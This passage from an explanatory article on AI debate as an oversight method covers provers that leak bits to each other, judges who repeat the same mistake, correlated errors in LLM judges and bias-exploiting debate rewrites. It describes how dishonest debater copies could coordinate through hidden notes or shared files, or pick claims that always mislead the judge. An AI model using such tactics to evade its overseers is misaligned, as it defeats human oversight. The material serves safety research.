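Two copies of a model may be imperfectly separated, for example if they have access to the same file or if the judge's question to one reveals what the other has said. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026) studies what two provers can achieve if they can exchange a limited number of bits after receiving their questions.

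If a game has value below 1 and answers of fixed length, the provers' chance of winning all N parallel copies still falls exponentially in N when they exchange at most cN bits in total, where c is a small enough constant. The proof uses the guessing argument described earlier, by which b exchanged bits raise the chance of winning by a factor of at most 2^b. When c is small enough, this factor grows more slowly with N than the chance of winning without communication falls, so their product still falls exponentially.

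The constant c can be tiny, as in the earlier example where offsetting each exchanged bit took about 66,500 extra rounds. The guessing argument also works when the judge uses a new pair of model copies for each round, and far fewer extra rounds are then needed. If each pair wins with probability at most 1/2, one extra pair offsets one leaked bit. A hidden note of 100 characters, or 800 bits, would require 800 extra pairs, compared with about 53 million extra rounds if the same two copies answered everything. The comparison with new pairs is inferred from the guessing argument and is not a result in the paper.

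Asadi and colleagues use parallel repetition to show that two provers can still prove every claim in NEXP in one round, even if they exchange any fixed polynomial number of bits. The verifier has to know the limit in advance and choose the number of copies to match. The answers grow in proportion to this limit, and the questions grow faster. If the provers can exchange as many bits as a question contains, they can share their questions and act as a single prover.

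The researchers also give a method that doesn't repeat the game, for one-way leaks from the first prover to the second. Suppose the verifier has a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and no assignment of values satisfies more than 1/16 of them. The verifier asks the first prover for values that satisfy a random condition. The first prover can then send three bits to the second, and the verifier asks the second for the value of one of the three variables.

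Three bits let the provers choose among eight assignments that they prepared in advance. Together, the eight satisfy at most half of the conditions, so at least half the time the verifier picks a condition that none of them satisfies. The first prover then has to give at least one variable a value that differs from the second prover's assignment. The verifier asks about that variable with probability at least 1/3, so it catches the provers at least 1/6 of the time.

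Asadi and colleagues conclude that cross-examination may not require physical separation if the verifier can limit how much the provers communicate. They also suggest questioning a single prover twice and limiting how much it can remember in between. Its memory of the first question then takes the place of communication between provers. For a language model, the judge could clear the context between the two questions except for a short note. The theorem would apply only if the judge could be sure the model had no other way to store information.

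## Judges who make the same mistake every time

Using new copies of the debaters for every debate stops a dishonest debater from linking the debates, but it doesn't stop the judge from falling for the same false argument in all of them. Repetition can therefore reduce error less than expected even when nobody coordinates the copies, because the question may cause the judge to make the same mistake each time.

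The theorems on parallel repetition deal with coordination across copies. They assume that the verifier's mistakes come from its coin tosses, which are fresh in every copy. In the graph protocol, a cheater can win only by guessing a coin toss, whatever the two graphs look like. People and language models also make some mistakes consistently. A judge who is sure that heavy objects fall faster than light ones may side with the wrong debater in every debate about falling objects.

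### When the risk of error depends on the question

Suppose a judge hears k debates about each of many false claims, and accepts a claim only if all k debates favor it. Let q be the probability that one debate about a particular claim misleads the judge into accepting it. If the debates about that claim are otherwise independent, all k mislead the judge with probability q^k. The judge's error rate over the whole set is therefore the average of q^k across the claims.

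Applying the product rule to the judge's overall error rate would instead give the kth power of the average q. For two or more debates, this is smaller than the average of q^k unless q is the same for every claim, in which case the two are equal. With two debates, the difference is the variance of q across claims.

For example, suppose 10% of false claims mislead the judge in every debate, and each of the others does so with probability 0.1, independently in each debate. One debate misleads the judge with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. The probability that five debates all mislead the judge is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1⁵, or just over 10%.

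| The judge accepts a false claim after | If every claim had a 19% risk | If 10% of claims always mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One debate | 19% | 19% |
| Two debates, both wrong | 3.6% | 10.9% |
| Five debates, all wrong | 0.025% | 10.0% |
| Five debates, at least three wrong | 5.1% | 10.8% |

The judge's mistakes coincide here, as the provers' wins do in Feige's agreement game, but without anyone planning it. Once the judge has accepted a false claim, the chance that it accepts the same claim again rises from 19% to 57%, because that claim is more likely to be one that always misleads the judge.

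More debates can't bring the error below 10% in this example. In general, the error under a unanimity rule falls towards the share of claims that mislead the judge every time. With majority voting, it approaches the share of claims that mislead the judge more than half the time, which can be higher than the error of a single debate. Suppose 30% of claims mislead the judge with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.01. The error is then 18.7% with one debate, 20.5% with a majority of five, and almost 30% with a very large number of debates.

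These results are consistent with the product rule for a single unlimited prover, because that rule concerns the worst false claim, while the 19% is an average over claims. If even one claim always misleads the judge, the soundness error is 1, and so is every power of it. We saw the same effect when copies shared a random string that could make all of them accept. A dishonest debater who can choose what to argue about may do much better than the average by picking such a claim.

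Engineers met this problem long before AI debate, when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and letting the versions vote on each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let q be the share of programmers whose version would fail on a given input. The expected failure rate of the voting system is then the average, over all inputs, of the binomial probability that most versions fail when each fails with probability q. They proved that the versions fail independently only if q is the same for practically every input. Because some inputs are harder than others, versions written independently can still fail together. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), concludes that the assumption of independent failures is untenable,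 although several versions can still be expected to be somewhat more reliable than one.

### Telling shared error from coordination

A cheater can coordinate only by seeing several copies at once, but a judge who repeats the same mistake will do so whether the debates run in sequence or in parallel. To tell the two problems apart, we could take questions with known answers, hold k debates on each in sequence and another k in parallel, and compare how often the judge accepts a false claim. If repetition reduces the error only in sequence, we should suspect coordination. If it doesn't reduce the error in either case, we should suspect a mistake that the debates share. This test is an inference from the theory, not an established method.

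The protocol DD2 shows the first pattern, since adding a second copy halves its error when the copies run in sequence but not when they run in parallel. The judge in the worked example shows the second, with an error of about 10% after five debates, whether they run in sequence or in parallel. If both problems are present, sequential repetition should reduce the error only partly, and parallel repetition should reduce it less.

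A human judge who remembers the first debate may simply repeat the first verdict, so the judge has to start each debate afresh. The shared error may also come from something other than the judge, as it does in the factoring test, where every copy uses the same secret. For example, an honest debater who can't find a certain flaw may miss it in every debate. Showing the same debates to other judges could help separate the debater's failure from the judge's.

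### Asking the same model again

A simpler experiment leaves out the debaters and asks one judge the same question repeatedly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict. This rate varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight tasks, while on one task 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts differed from its most common one.

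The majority verdict from 11 runs matched the majority from all 50 about 95% of the time. Repetition therefore removed most of the random variation, but it could only show which verdict the model gave most often. We can't learn from this experiment how often that verdict was wrong, because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs in which both answers were good. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, so a verdict can be stable over many runs and still depend on the wording.

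Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used questions with known answers, including LLMBar, a dataset of 419 pairs of answers chosen to be difficult for AI judges. On that dataset, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, picked the better answer 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, because a majority vote amplifies the errors of a judge that is usually wrong, but its actual accuracy hardly changed.

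The researchers measured how strongly the errors in repeated votes were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that a model is either always right or always wrong on each question. On LLMBar, the Qwen3 models scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and MiniMax's models scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The judge in our worked example would score 0.47, so the real judges' errors depended even more on the question.

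Yang and colleagues also tested the formula for majority voting. Predictions that treated the votes as independent typically differed from the observed accuracy on LLMBar by 7.8 percentage points. Letting q vary between questions reduced the typical difference to 0.8 points. The researchers fitted the amount of variation to the same votes, so this checks how well the formula describes the data but doesn't test whether it predicts new results.

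### Asking different models

If one model keeps making the same mistake, the obvious alternative is to ask several models. This helps only if they make different mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on three datasets about drawing conclusions from short texts. For two of the datasets, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For the third, they had to choose which of two explanations fits a story better. Each test used 1,000 items, and the right answer to each was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

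To express how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli converted the panel into an equivalent number of independent votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. On the first dataset r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. This formula describes how much the average vote varies, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority.

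All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of similar accuracy. Some overlap is natural because people also disagree about these items, but most of the gap between the panel and independent judges remained after Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed.

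Other panels have similar limits. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten openly available models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge panels from five small models, and the best panel barely beat the best single model.

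| Study | Number of models voting | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first sentence dataset | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second sentence dataset | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, story dataset | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| *SLMJury* | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results. Someone who doesn't know which model is best may still gain from a vote. On Kohli's first dataset, the nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel beat a randomly chosen member by 4.5 percentage points.

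A judge's confidence doesn't reliably identify the mistakes it shares with other judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models on the 84 cases that one automated judge got wrong with the most confidence. The language models repeated the wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong.

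Models' errors also overlap when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, although those forecasters answered different questions.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covers 349 models, found that errors tend to overlap more between models from the same company and between more accurate models. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are more likely to be shared by other accurate models.

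### Voting after a debate

A good debate might remove a blind spot by showing the judge the missing fact. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when judges couldn't see the debaters' evidence, while Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when weaker models could see everything, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people also couldn't see the sources, and judged claims about COVID-19 from the AI systems' arguments alone.

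Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for the five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, all on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the basic debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three turns each. People picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single copy argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, accuracy didn't improve.

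The researchers then combined the judges' answers into group votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When confident judges got more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These gains are differences between votes before and after a debate, so they don't measure the benefit of voting itself. Individual judges in the debate and deliberation experiments, which supplied the votes, were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate and simple majority voting added little.

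Carro and colleagues used copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as the model judges and instructed each to start with either a true or a false belief about the topic. In every panel, one belief was held by one more judge than the other, and the true belief had the majority half the time. After the debate, three-judge panels voted correctly 53.8% of the time and seven-judge panels 56.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

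The results for single judges explain why. After a debate, judges with the true belief were right 93% of the time, and judges with the false belief only 8%. The experiment deliberately gave many judges the same false belief, and neither debate nor voting corrected it. The experiment didn't measure how often ordinary panels share a false belief.

Discussion among judges helped only when the judges differed. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, with different personas, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussing the debate, while panels of seven copies of the same model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so we can't tell which change helped. They also didn't test simple voting with the mixed panels.

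### Blind spots that debaters can use

A judge's blind spots are more dangerous if a debater can exploit them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, padding, logical fallacies or anchoring, which takes advantage of people's tendency to rely too much on what they hear first.

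These rewrites moved verdicts towards the side they favoured by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues favoured the right side as often as the wrong one, so the shift reflects persuasion rather than accuracy. Adding more judges who read the same speeches wouldn't cancel the shift, because the rewrites push them all in the same direction. The size of the shift may not be typical, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six model judges towards the favoured side and none away from it.

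People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so part of this difference may come from some stories being easier than others. If the order itself matters, the judge can hold each debate twice and swap the speakers, since repeating it in the same order would repeat the bias.

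### More rounds and more debates

The judge could also let each debate run longer. Elasky and colleagues tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge. The stronger model proposed a solution and also played a critic who could agree or disagree with it. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

The critic helped the judge in three of the five pairings. In those three, removing the rebuttals and keeping only the opening statements changed just 1% to 6% of the verdicts. In the other two pairings, extra rounds didn't help either. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges often summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic,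 but only 16% to 31% with one.

Yang and colleagues saw much larger changes when two judges debated each other. When they paired Qwen3-1.7B with a stronger judge, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But their program treated any unreadable answer in the first round as a vote for the first option and didn't record how often this happened, so they don't credit the improvement to debate.

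The studies by Carro and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Elasky and colleagues don't compare parallel with sequential repetition. Carro and colleagues distinguish simultaneous from sequential debate, but by this they mean whether the two debaters in a single debate speak at the same time or take turns. Every judge on their model panels sees the same debate, so the panels measure what happens when several judges assess one debate, not whether a dishonest debater could exploit several debates at once.
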